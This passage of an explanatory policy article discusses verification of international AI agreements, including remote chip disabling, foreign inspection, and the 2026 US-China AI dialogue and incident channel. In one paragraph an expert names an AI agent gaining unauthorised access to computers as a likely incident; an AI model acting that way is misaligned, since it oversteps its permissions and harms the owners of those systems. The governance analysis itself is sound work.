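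Another objection is that the hardware will arrive too late. Inspectors can start without it by watching the chips in person, limiting the connections between them or confirming that they are switched off. This would be expensive and interrupt a lot of legitimate work, but it could cover the years until better tools are ready.

The delay is more serious if algorithms keep improving. If training efficiency tripled every year, nine years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability nearly 20,000-fold. Scher's team relies on the research restrictions to slow this progress. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of ability. They would use verification to ensure that people understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar models spread. Late hardware is therefore a bigger problem for a decades-long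 halt than for temporary oversight of the frontier.

The system could also concentrate power. The draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance, and countries outside the council would have no vote in that decision. Scher's team replies that without an agreement, superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. The team suggests shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it gives a sceptical government little reason to let two foreign powers switch off its data centres.

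Baker and colleagues describe a less threatening version of the chip lock. Each country would issue permissions for its own chips, using a small set of machines whose communications foreign inspectors could monitor. The inspectors would see whether the country was licensing undeclared chips, but could not shut anything down. This seems a better basis for an agreement between rivals, although they would still need another way to respond to a violation, such as sanctions.

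### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted anything close to either design. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China included both in an eight-point consensus after the summit. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information the two sides would share.

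Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. The channel would depend on domestic monitoring, because both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

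In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This could help both sides agree on what a dangerous test result looks like, but it would not give either country access to the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on renting advanced chips. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, China opposed the restrictions, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports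 a pledge to cooperate more on AI but no major breakthrough.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He named no way to check this in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Checking would be difficult because a log can record that an officer approved an attack, but not whether the officer considered the decision or simply accepted the machine's advice. The two leaders' next scheduled meeting was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

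VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The two governments may also disagree about who should be in charge. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while the Scher team's draft would start with a two-member council.

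The incident channel could carry a request for clarification like the one in the example. But the two countries have no shared chip register that would reveal the gap, and neither has promised to admit inspectors if its answer is unconvincing.

In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", staff at AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. Some work on these tools could begin without a treaty. A company could volunteer a data centre for a pilot of power sensors or network taps, and a government could pay security experts to try to defeat the devices.
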